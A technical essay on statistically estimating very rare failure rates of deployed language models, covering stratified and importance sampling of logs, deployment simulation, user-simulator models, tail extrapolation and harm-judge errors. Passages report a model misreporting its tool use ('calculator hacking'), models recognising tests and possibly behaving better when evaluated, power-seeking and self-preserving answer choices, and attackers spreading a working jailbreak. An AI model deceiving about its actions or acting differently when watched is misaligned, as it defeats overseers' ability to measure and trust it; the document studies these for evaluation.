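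Suppose attackers send one message in a million and spread their attempts evenly over 1,000 tricks, only one of which works, and it works every time. They contribute 10⁻⁹ to the failure rate. Then someone posts the working trick online and all the attackers switch to it. Their contribution rises a thousandfold to 10⁻⁶, although the model hasn't changed and they send no more messages than before. If the company blocks the trick, the rate falls until the attackers find another.

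A log from before the post would contain the working trick about once in a billion messages. An exact formula for π on the day of that log would have given the correct failure rate for that day, but it would have been useless for forecasting the next day's rate. Attackers therefore create a problem beyond the missing density, because their distribution depends on r(x), the quantity the evaluator is trying to measure, and changes whenever they learn something new about the model.

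Attackers who send a share A of all messages can add at most A to the failure rate, even if every attempt succeeds. In the example, that limit is 10⁻⁶, and the attackers reach it once they all know the trick. A trick that works may attract more attackers, which would raise A and therefore the limit. A separate test can measure how hard the model is to break by counting the attempts a skilled attacker needs to find a working prompt. The evaluator should report that count next to the failure rate for ordinary users instead of averaging the two.

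## How far can stratified sampling of logged prompts go?

Ordinary stratified sampling needs no formula for π(x), so an evaluator with a large traffic log can use it on real users' prompts. For prompts that a classifier marks as risky, it can cut the number of answers to generate and judge more than a thousandfold. It does little to show that the remaining prompts are safe, and when p is near one in a million, most of the uncertainty comes from those prompts.

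### Two-phase sampling

In the first phase, the evaluator runs a cheap classifier over all N prompts in the log and sorts them into strata by score. If Nₖ prompts land in stratum k, its estimated weight is Nₖ/N. In the second phase, the evaluator picks nₖ prompts at random from each stratum, has the tested model answer each one once, and counts the failures sₖ. The estimate is

estimate of p = Σ (Nₖ/N) (sₖ/nₖ), summed over all strata.

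Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. The estimate doesn't use the probability π(x), because the logged prompts already occur in the right proportions and picking at random within a stratum preserves them. The estimate is unbiased if the log is a random sample of the traffic and the evaluator fixes the score thresholds and numbers of trials in advance.

Counting the weights instead of knowing them adds some variance. To a close approximation,

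variance of the estimate ≈ Σ Wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ + (1/N) Σ Wₖ (pₖ − p)².

The first sum is the variance when the weights are known, and more trials reduce it. The second sum comes from chance in which prompts were logged, and only a larger log reduces it.

The method therefore reduces the number of answers and verdicts needed, but not the number of logged prompts. Every prompt needs a score, so the classifier has to use very little computation. OpenAI describes a tool, LASER, that combines logistic classifiers, which meet this requirement, with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. Picking such data helps an evaluator find failures, but estimating a rate also requires knowing how likely each prompt was to be picked.

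### The low-risk 99.9 percent

Suppose a company has a log of 100 million prompts and a classifier that sorts them into three strata:

| Score | Weight | Logged prompts | Prompts tested | Failure rate | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Middle | 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Low | 0.999 | 99.9 million | 100,000 | unknown | unknown |

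The top two strata together contribute 6 × 10⁻⁷ to p. The evaluator can expect about 50 failures among the high-score prompts and 5 among the middle ones, which gives a relative error of about 14 percent for this part of p. If low-score prompts never failed, direct sampling would need about 86 million answers to reach the same relative error, compared with 51,000 here.

The saving in money is smaller because the whole log has to be scored. At a tenth of a cent per trial, the 51,000 answers cost $51 and the 86 million cost $86,000. If scoring a prompt costs a hundredth as much as a trial, scoring the log adds $1,000 to the $51.

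The log also has to be this large. A log of ten million prompts would contain only about 100 with a high score, and testing each of them once would produce about five failures.

The low-score stratum limits how precisely the method can estimate p. If none of the 100,000 tests in that stratum fails, then by the rule of three, the failure rate there could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁵. The stratum could then contribute fifty times as much to p as the other two combined, so the evaluator knows only that p lies between about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵.

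A single failure in the low-score stratum would also add 1 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, raising it from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Lowering the limit for this stratum to 6 × 10⁻⁷ takes about five million tests without a failure. That would cost $5,000, which many companies could afford, but p could still be twice the measured part. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the measured part would take 50 million tests without a failure.

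Stratification barely lowers this kind of limit. If the evaluator instead tested five million prompts drawn at random from the whole log, about three would fail, and the 95 percent upper limit on p would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The stratified test gives a limit of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, without allowing for error in the top two strata.

### What could justify trusting the classifier?

The limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ does not rely on any assumption about how good the classifier is. If low-score prompts failed at that rate, the top two strata would contain only 2 percent of all failures. Evidence that the classifier misses far fewer failures than that could lower the limit without more tests.

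Suppose people found 60 failures without using the classifier, and the classifier puts all 60 prompts in the top two strata. By the rule of three, the classifier misses at most about 5 percent of failures, so the low-score stratum contributes no more than about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ to the overall failure rate. Establishing that limit by testing would take about 95 million answers without a failure.

This works only if the 60 failures are a random sample of all the model's failures, which is very hard to obtain. User complaints would miss some failures, because a user who asks for weapon instructions and gets them has no reason to complain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, where the measured rate of rule-breaking content correlates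 only weakly with confirmed user reports. Failures that a safety team finds by attacking the model are also a biased sample, because the team probably looks for the same kinds of danger that the classifier learned to recognise.

A second signal unrelated to the risk score could help. OpenAI uses judge models to look for logged conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and finds that these are roughly twice as likely to contain a problem. A twofold difference is too small to make good strata, but reading these conversations might reveal failures that the classifier missed.

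The evaluator could also extrapolate from how the failure rate changes with the score. In the example, the rate falls 500-fold from the high stratum to the middle one. If it fell another 500-fold, low-score prompts would fail once in five million and contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷, a third as much as the other two strata. But the trend may not continue. It is safer to assume only that the rate never rises as the score falls, but this saves no tests, because showing that prompts just below the threshold fail fewer than 6 times in ten million also takes five million answers without a failure.

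A classifier can also become unreliable when the model changes. Calculator hacking, the behaviour behind OpenAI's largest forecasting error, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A classifier trained on earlier failures, or one that looks for dangerous requests, would probably have given low scores to the prompts that caused this. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of uniformly sampled conversations would have caught the behaviour before release. Some of the test budget should therefore go to low-score prompts even when the classifier has a good record.

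### Importance sampling within the strata

The evaluator doesn't have to treat all prompts in a stratum alike. Stratified importance sampling draws riskier prompts more often within each stratum, then gives them less weight. If the evaluator draws prompt x from stratum k with probability qₖ(x), the estimated failure rate of the stratum is

(1/nₖ) Σ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) / [Nₖ qₖ(xᵢ)], summed over the nₖ draws.

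In a stratum of 1,000 logged prompts, a uniform draw picks each prompt with probability 0.001. If the evaluator instead draws one prompt with probability 0.004 and the model fails on it, that failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.004, or one quarter. The evaluator can calculate these weights without an explicit probability density for users' messages, because the evaluator chooses among logged prompts and sets every probability.

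In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this as a way to count classifiers' mistakes. The table shows how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with random sampling.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
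| Company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

Combining stratification with importance sampling usually beat either one alone. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random sampling. On another set of digits, however, with 80 labels, importance sampling alone gained a factor of 3.44 and the combination only 2.20. An adaptive version of importance sampling, which updates its probabilities as labels arrive, did better still on MNIST, with a gain of 10.31 at 100 labels.

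Even the rarest errors in these tests were about 7,000 times as common as the failures in the three-stratum example. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also give each stratum trials in proportion to its size, because they consider the best allocation infeasible without labels. With 51,000 trials, the high-score stratum in the example would get about half a trial under that rule. To estimate the rate of rare failures, the evaluator would have to oversample whole strata as well as individual prompts.

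### How online platforms measure rule-breaking content

Social media companies have used similar methods for years to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. They count views rather than posts because one post may reach a million people and another nobody, much as π gives more weight to a common prompt than to a rare one.

Meta's *Prevalence*, a page last updated in March 2025, explains how the company samples views on Facebook and Instagram and has people label the content. Meta uses stratified sampling for some types of violation. For example, if violations were more common in Groups than in the main feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. It reports the result as a range with 95 percent confidence, such as 18 to 20 violating views per 10,000.

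For the rarest violations, Meta often finds too few examples to estimate a rate, so it publishes only an upper limit. It gives the example of a 0.04 percent limit for terrorist propaganda. About 7,500 random views with no violations would support that limit. Meta also warns that these limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports even when prevalence has not changed.

Pinterest's system chooses individual items instead of sampling a few large strata at different rates. Each day, it draws items with probability proportional to

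C × (s + ε),

where C is the number of views an item received that day, s is its risk score, and ε is a small positive constant. Of two items with equal views, one with a score of 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.01, and it then counts for about a fiftieth as much. The constant ε keeps every viewed item in play, however low its score. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

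A language model then labels the sampled items. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, violations were 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in samples drawn using the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a change of 5 to 6.5 percent in the average rate from one week to the next. Pinterest keeps the violation rates confidential, so these figures don't show how rare a violation the system can measure.

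Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population in which 0.5 percent of items broke a rule, and raised the score to different powers before sampling. Using the score unchanged narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent compared with ignoring it, and squaring it narrowed the interval by about another 15 percent. But raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unchanged score, because the sample then depended on a few items with very large weights.

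In a second simulation, making the score less accurate kept the estimate within 0.3 percent of the truth on average but widened the interval by up to 63 percent. As with strata, a bad score reduces precision but causes no bias. When failures are very rare, though, the only sign of lost precision may be a long run of zeros followed by one failure with an enormous weight. Pinterest flags days when a few such items dominate the estimate, and human experts check them.

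Platforms' classifiers score the content itself, which gives them an advantage over an evaluator who scores only prompts. A chatbot company can likewise score each logged answer from a deployed model together with its prompt, then judge a subsample. This requires no new answers, and it can catch a rare harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, which a score based on the prompt would miss. It doesn't work for an unreleased model, because the log contains none of that model's answers.

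### Re-running past conversations on a new model

Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, comparing the rates the method predicted with those they measured after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For example, if a behaviour's true rate were 10 in 100,000, the method would typically predict about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

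The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers. The first column of figures gives the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
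| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it predicted a large fall in invented facts when the rate actually rose. For many categories, assuming no change worked about as well. The simulation scored better than that assumption on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It did help when behaviour changed, giving the closer prediction in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

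Models also seem to treat the re-run conversations like real ones. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own conversations, it labelled 5.1 percent of the re-run ones and 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests. It correctly labelled nearly all of the traditional safety and ability tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, and no weighting of strata would correct for that.

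All of these behaviours are more common than one in a million. The lowest rate in the table, 0.9 in 100,000, would correspond to about two cases among the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations uniformly, and they note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest using stratified sampling in future, choosing conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting the estimate for that choice.

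As the three-stratum example shows, a classifier could lead the evaluator to most failures of the kinds it recognises while needing few new answers. Failures in conversations that look ordinary would remain as hard to find as they are now. Better sampling also wouldn't remove the simulation's errors, which caused most of the largest misses in OpenAI's forecasts.

### Private logs and public substitutes

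Users' messages are private, which limits who can run these tests and on which prompts. Users who refused permission are missing from OpenAI's log and may discuss more sensitive matters than the others do. Finding no failures on the logged prompts wouldn't show that the failure rate on the missing ones is low. OpenAI also removed identifying details automatically, which may affect results on the few prompts where a small change in wording makes a large difference.

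Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram from its prevalence figures. A chatbot company can't do that, because private conversations make up most or all of its traffic.

Two-phase sampling at least reduces how much text the evaluator has to keep, which is only a count for each stratum from the first phase and the sampled prompts from the second. Pinterest's system selects its sample as items arrive. It gives each item the number −log(U)/w, where U is random between 0 and 1 and w is the item's sampling weight, and keeps the items with the smallest numbers. A chat service could score each message on arrival, add it to its stratum's count, and keep a random sample from each stratum. In the three-stratum example, it would store 151,000 of 100 million prompts, though it would still need permission to score the messages.

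Outside researchers usually have no access to company logs, so they must rely on public collections such as WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) re-ran about 100,000 WildChat conversations on five OpenAI models. A behaviour has to occur about three times in 100,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size.

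Using all of WildChat wouldn't help much with rarer failures. If its million conversations had the same mix as the traffic in the example, they would contain about ten high-score prompts, counting one prompt per conversation. Those ten would produce an average of 0.5 failures in total.

The public collection has a different mix of prompts in any case. Volunteers supplied the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access to older models, knowing that these conversations would be published. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had one or two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting. People with something to hide were probably less likely to take part, so a public collection may have its poorest coverage in the strata that matter most for safety.

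Sheahan and Carroll found the public data useful for ordinary chat failures. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six categories that they linked to agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) as for the other categories.

### Agents and their tools

An agent's log records messages, along with each command the agent ran and its result, and one task can involve hundreds of these steps. If the old model opened one file and the new model opens another, the log doesn't contain the result the new model needs. Running the new model on live systems could provide that result, but might also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

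Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, for which they had the full state of the code. The second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

Another model judged realism by comparing a real run with a simulated one and choosing which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

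That is a strong result for typical tasks, but a rare failure may depend on a rare tool result, such as an unexpected error or a password left in a file. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The test described above could come out near 50 percent even if the imitator produced such events only a tenth as often as real tools do, because few runs contain them. The original run is also a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different path, which is when it is most likely to fail in a new way.

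## What can stand in for the missing density?

Two things can substitute for a formula for π(x). One is a language model trained on users' messages, which assigns a probability to any prompt. The other is extrapolation from the riskiest prompts in a sample to riskier ones that the sample is too small to contain, which doesn't require a density. Both can give estimates for failures too rare to count in a log, but they assume that rare prompts follow patterns visible in common ones, and a log has too few rare prompts to check this.

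### A language model that writes prompts

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without assistant training and trained it on 343,951 WildChat conversations. The model learned to predict each user message from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted.

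Such a model assigns a probability q(x) to each prompt x. Because the model can be restarted and its density is explicit, an evaluator can substitute q for π and run the EMUS protocol for known distributions, importance sampling over prompts, or a weighted ensemble of partial messages. The model also gives the probability of a user's reply to a new answer, which is the missing factor in longer conversations. Angell and colleagues propose using a user simulator in this way to extend their method to several turns.

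UserLM-8b predicts users' words better when given a summary, but those summaries need a source. If they come from a log, the simulated conversations will only cover goals that someone in the log had.

Chemists have already run umbrella sampling on a learned model. *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* (Xie, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to BioEmu, which generates protein structures in roughly their natural proportions. For a moderately stable protein, about one structure in 19 million is unfolded, so finding enough of them by direct sampling would take on the order of a year on one graphics processor. Umbrella sampling reduces this to minutes or hours.

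Xie and colleagues treat BioEmu's own distribution as the target, so their method estimates how often BioEmu produces an unfolded protein. Chemists can compare the result with laboratory measurements of the protein's stability, but an evaluator has no independent measurement of how often users send a very rare kind of prompt.

### How far the estimate can be from the truth

Suppose the tested model always fails on a set of prompts A and never fails on any others. The true failure rate is then π(A), the share of real prompts that belong to A. EMUS run on the prompt model converges to q(A), so even with unlimited computation an error remains of

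|π(A) − q(A)|.

If the failure probability r(x) varies between prompts, the error is |Σ (π(x) − q(x)) r(x)|. This is at most the total variation distance between π and q, which is the largest value of |π(A) − q(A)| over all sets A of prompts.

This limit helps little when failures are rare. Suppose q is an extremely good model of users, with a distance of 0.01, so that the share it gives any set of prompts is within one percentage point of the true share. If π(A) is one in a million, q(A) could still be zero or about 10,000 times too high. To guarantee a relative error of at most 10 percent, the distance would have to be no more than 10⁻⁷.

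Perplexity, the usual measure of fit, cannot show whether a model is that good. It is the geometric mean of the inverse probability that the model gives to each token of real text. On messages from WildChat users it had not seen in training, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 5.60 without summaries, against 26.19 for a Llama assistant of the same size told to act as a user. This is a large improvement, but common messages account for nearly all of the score.

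Suppose one message in a million belongs to A, but q gives A a probability of only one in a billion. The estimated failure rate is then 1,000 times too low. If messages average 20 tokens, this mistake alone may raise the perplexity by only about 0.000002.

The training data are also sparse at this level. Naous and colleagues trained on roughly 700,000 user messages, so a kind of message that makes up one in a million has about an even chance of being absent. If it is absent, the model estimates its probability by generalising from other messages.

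### How closely simulated users match real ones

UserLM-8b's opening messages have almost the same variety of words as those of real users. Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, rated its messages 80 percent human on average, compared with 90 percent for real messages and 3 percent for GPT-4o acting as a user.

UserLM-8b fits a different group of people less well. Its perplexity rose from 5.60 on WildChat to 14.92 on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. That is a factor of 2.7, while the Llama assistant's perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.5. PRISM is probably harder to predict in general, but UserLM-8b's larger rise suggests that it also learned habits specific to WildChat's users.

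Ordinary assistants are much easier to tell apart from people. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, a model acting as a user averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. A classifier given one random message of each kind would rate the real one as more likely to be real 88 percent of the time. The researchers tried telling the model to be terse, revising the instructions repeatedly and showing it real messages. With every version, a classifier comparing whole sessions still scored at least 85 percent, where guessing would score 50.

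Mehri and colleagues trained a classifier for each of their 24 simulators, using equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. The classifiers were 91 to 99.6 percent accurate. With this even split, no classifier can have an accuracy above (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between real and simulated conversations. An accuracy of 91 percent therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.82, millions of times the 10⁻⁷ needed for the guarantee. Some of that distance may come from the assistants, because the real users talked to an older one.

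A large distance does not prove the estimated failure rate is wrong, because the differences might be unrelated to failures. But some probably do matter, because they concern wording. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced users' terse, businesslike messages and commands, and it added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that real users seldom wrote.

The best choice of simulator is also unclear. UserLM-8b came closer to real users than any other single simulator on Mehri and colleagues' writing tasks, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations. But it scored only 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where the best simulator scored 76 and a separate group of people scored 92.7. Trying several simulators gives some idea of the uncertainty, but agreement between them is weak evidence because many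 behave more like one another than like real users.

Safety training can also make a prompt generator refuse to write some of the most dangerous requests. Angell and colleagues chose Grok-3 to reword harmful requests because it refused less often than comparable models, but it still refused four of the 313, all related to biosecurity. UserLM-8b may refuse less often because it started from a model that probably lacked the usual safety training.

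Even a perfect model of WildChat's users would not exactly match a company's current users, and a model trained on WildChat would add errors of its own. When Sheahan and Carroll used real WildChat conversations to predict failure rates in OpenAI's traffic, the average error was about a factor of three. Within each category of misbehaviour, the order of OpenAI's models by WildChat failure rate was similar to their order by real failure rate, with an average rank correlation of 0.57 (1 would be perfect agreement).

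### Correcting the prompt model with a classifier

A classifier that can tell real prompts from simulated ones can also help correct the estimate. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of logged and simulated prompts and trains a classifier to give the probability c(x) that prompt x is real. In such a mixture, the correct probability is π(x)/(π(x) + q(x)). The odds are therefore

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = π(x) / q(x).

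This is the weight that importance sampling needs. With N simulated prompts, the corrected estimate is

estimate of p = (1/N) Σ [c(xᵢ) / (1 − c(xᵢ))] h(xᵢ, yᵢ).

For EMUS, the evaluator can multiply q(x) by the same odds and use the result as the explicit density.

The correction works well when the simulator's mistakes are visible in ordinary prompts. Suppose 30 percent of real prompts are terse but only 5 percent of simulated ones are, and the model fails on 20 in a million terse prompts and 1 in a million others. The true failure rate is 6.7 in a million, but the simulated prompts give an estimate of 1.95 in a million. A good classifier gives each terse prompt a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each of the others a weight of 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74, which brings the estimate to 6.7.

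Now suppose that all the failures on terse prompts come from blunt requests for weapon instructions, and that these requests make up only a tenth as large a share of the simulator's terse prompts as of real ones. The classifier's training data contains hardly any such requests, real or simulated, so it gives them the same weight of 6 as other terse prompts. The corrected estimate is 1.3 in a million, about a fifth of the true rate.

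More simulated examples would not solve this. Summing q(x) × π(x)/q(x) over the prompts in A gives π(A), so learning the average correction for A amounts to measuring how often real users send prompts in A. The evaluator needs real examples from A to measure this, and a log contains too few of them.

Small errors in the classifier's probabilities can also cause large errors in the weights. If the correct probability that a prompt is real is 0.9999 and the classifier gives 0.999, the weight is about 999 instead of 9,999. This barely affects the classifier's accuracy, but it can greatly change the estimated failure rate if the prompt is one of the few that fail.

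A simpler correction uses only the risk score. Suppose a log of 100 million prompts contains 1,000 with a high score, or one in 100,000, but the prompt model produces only one per million prompts. Weighting the simulated high-score prompts by ten corrects their total share, with a sampling error of about 3 percent. The weighting does not correct the mix of prompts within the high-score group, and it cannot correct the shares of groups too rare to appear in the log.

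### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the failure probability of each prompt in a sample, r(x), without modelling the prompts themselves. They call r(x) the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that produces no harmful answer in a single test may have a failure probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and knowing which helps predict the highest failure probability in a larger sample.

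The method works as follows:

1. Estimate r(x) for each of m prompts.
2. Convert it into a score, s = −log(−log r(x)), which rises as r(x) rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of sampled prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = as + b, where a is negative.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

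The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a high value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues argue informally that this type should apply here, then test it by experiment.

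Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the line gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. Making the number of prompts ten times as large has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase divides the exponent by 1.5 again:

| Riskiest prompt in | Failure probability | Basis |
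|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Sample |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Sample |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

Adding up the failure probabilities along the whole of the same line also gives a forecast of the average failure rate p, about 1.3 in a million. About 9 percent of this comes from the range the 1,000 prompts cover, and the other 91 percent comes from prompts riskier than the top one in 1,000. Most of the estimate therefore depends on the line continuing beyond that range.

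### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues estimated failure probabilities for four Anthropic models and compared forecasts made from small subsets of the prompts with results on much larger subsets.

They forecast the failure probability of the riskiest prompt, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50 percent, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. Only the last is directly related to p, because its average over random sets of n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

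Each error in this table is the factor by which an estimate is typically off, converted from the average error on a logarithmic scale. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Quantity | Prompts used | Forecast for | Line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest prompt | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 47 | 235 |
| Share above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | Shares too small to appear in the sample | 6 | 4,500 |
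| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | 19 | 330 |

Fitting the tail separately is clearly better than fitting a curve to all the prompts, but the errors are still large: 28 percent of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by more than a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve, so the line is less likely to make a model look safer than it is.

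To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, instead of the total probability of all harmful answers. The same information in different words did not count, so the true failure probabilities were higher.

In a smaller but more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the riskiest prompt in the small sample would remain the riskiest. But they extrapolated to at most 10,000 prompts, and with at most 500 answers per prompt they could not measure failure probabilities much below one in 500. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could estimate much smaller probabilities.

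The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medical advice. The researchers measured how likely an assistant with each prompt was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability for a single question were typically wrong by about 15 percent. But choosing between two listed answers is much simpler than writing a harmful one, and many of these probabilities were already high.

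None of these forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample they came from. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to one day of ChatGPT traffic, 2.5 billion messages, would extrapolate by a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue at such scales, but they did not have enough prompts to test this.

### What a new kind of prompt does to a forecast

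Angell and colleagues tested a simpler forecast on their 7,725 reworded requests. They randomly chose 30 percent of these for fitting and held out the other 70 percent. They then forecast the chance that at least one of n unseen prompts would have a failure probability above a threshold τ:

chance = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ,

where F(τ) is the share of the fitting prompts at or below the threshold. If 2 percent of the fitting prompts exceed it, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent.

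The forecasts closely matched the results on the held-out prompts. But the formula uses the observed shares directly, without fitting a line to the tail, so it assigns zero probability to a prompt riskier than the riskiest one in the fitting set. It also forecasts the risk of the worst prompt, which can be a poor guide to p. The model may fail half the time on the worst of a million prompts and almost never on the rest, or it may fail equally rarely on all of them.

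The held-out prompts were also very similar to the prompts used for fitting. Each request had 25 versions, which were split at random, so almost every held-out prompt had another version of the same request in the fitting set. Grok-3 had written all the versions. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from more rewordings by the same source, but not that it can predict the risk from different requests or users.

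Jones and colleagues likewise drew their fitting and test prompts from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Within each topic, one model wrote all the prompts from the same instructions. Real traffic comes from people with different aims and habits, so a line that fits the riskiest prompts of one group may not fit those of another.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example came from real traffic, and one user in 100,000 sends a kind of prompt that always makes the model fail. There is a 99 percent chance that the sample contains no such prompt. The line then still gives a failure rate of 1.3 in a million, but the true rate is about 11 in a million. If the sample does contain one, its score is infinite, because r(x) is 1, and the method cannot fit a line to the ten highest scores. Even a prompt that makes the model fail 99 percent of the time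 would score so far above the others that it would largely determine the slope.

Fitting a separate line for each known kind of prompt would help with a mixture if the sample contains enough of each kind. The evaluator can also fit the line to 1,000 prompts and compare its forecast with the risk of the riskiest prompts in a log of 100,000. This check would reveal many kinds of prompt that make up one in 10,000 messages, but few that make up one in ten million.

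Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the prompts that users send. A new kind of prompt would then affect the forecast once it appeared among the measured prompts, although the model might already have answered some prompts of that kind harmfully.

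## What do the harm judge's mistakes do to a very small rate?

When a model fails once in a million answers, a harm judge that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in ten thousand will produce about a hundred false alarms for every real failure. Subtracting the expected false alarms rarely helps, because their rate is usually too hard to estimate precisely enough. Having people recheck the flagged answers works much better, but it won't find failures the judge missed.

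Let t be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of real failures that it flags. Let f be its false-positive rate, the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports

observed rate = t p + f (1 − p).

Suppose the true failure rate p is one in a million, and the judge flags 90 percent of failures and 1 in 10,000 safe answers. The observed rate is then 9 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴, or about 1.009 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 100 times the true rate. Only about nine of every 1,000 flagged answers are real failures.

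Misses distort the estimate much less than false alarms do. A judge that misses 10 percent of failures can lower the reported rate by at most 10 percent, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as failures become rarer. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is about one in 1,000, and below that the reported rate is too high. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the instructions for Pinterest's judge to minimise false alarms, as long as it still catches enough violations.

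Judges often flag safe answers when the material is difficult. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, people checked a judge's verdicts on 500 answers. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. In a similar check for *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tested agents with a memory, the judge had flagged 112 of 678 safe answers and missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones. Both judges would probably do much better on everyday answers such as recipes, but if a model fails once in a million answers, even a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

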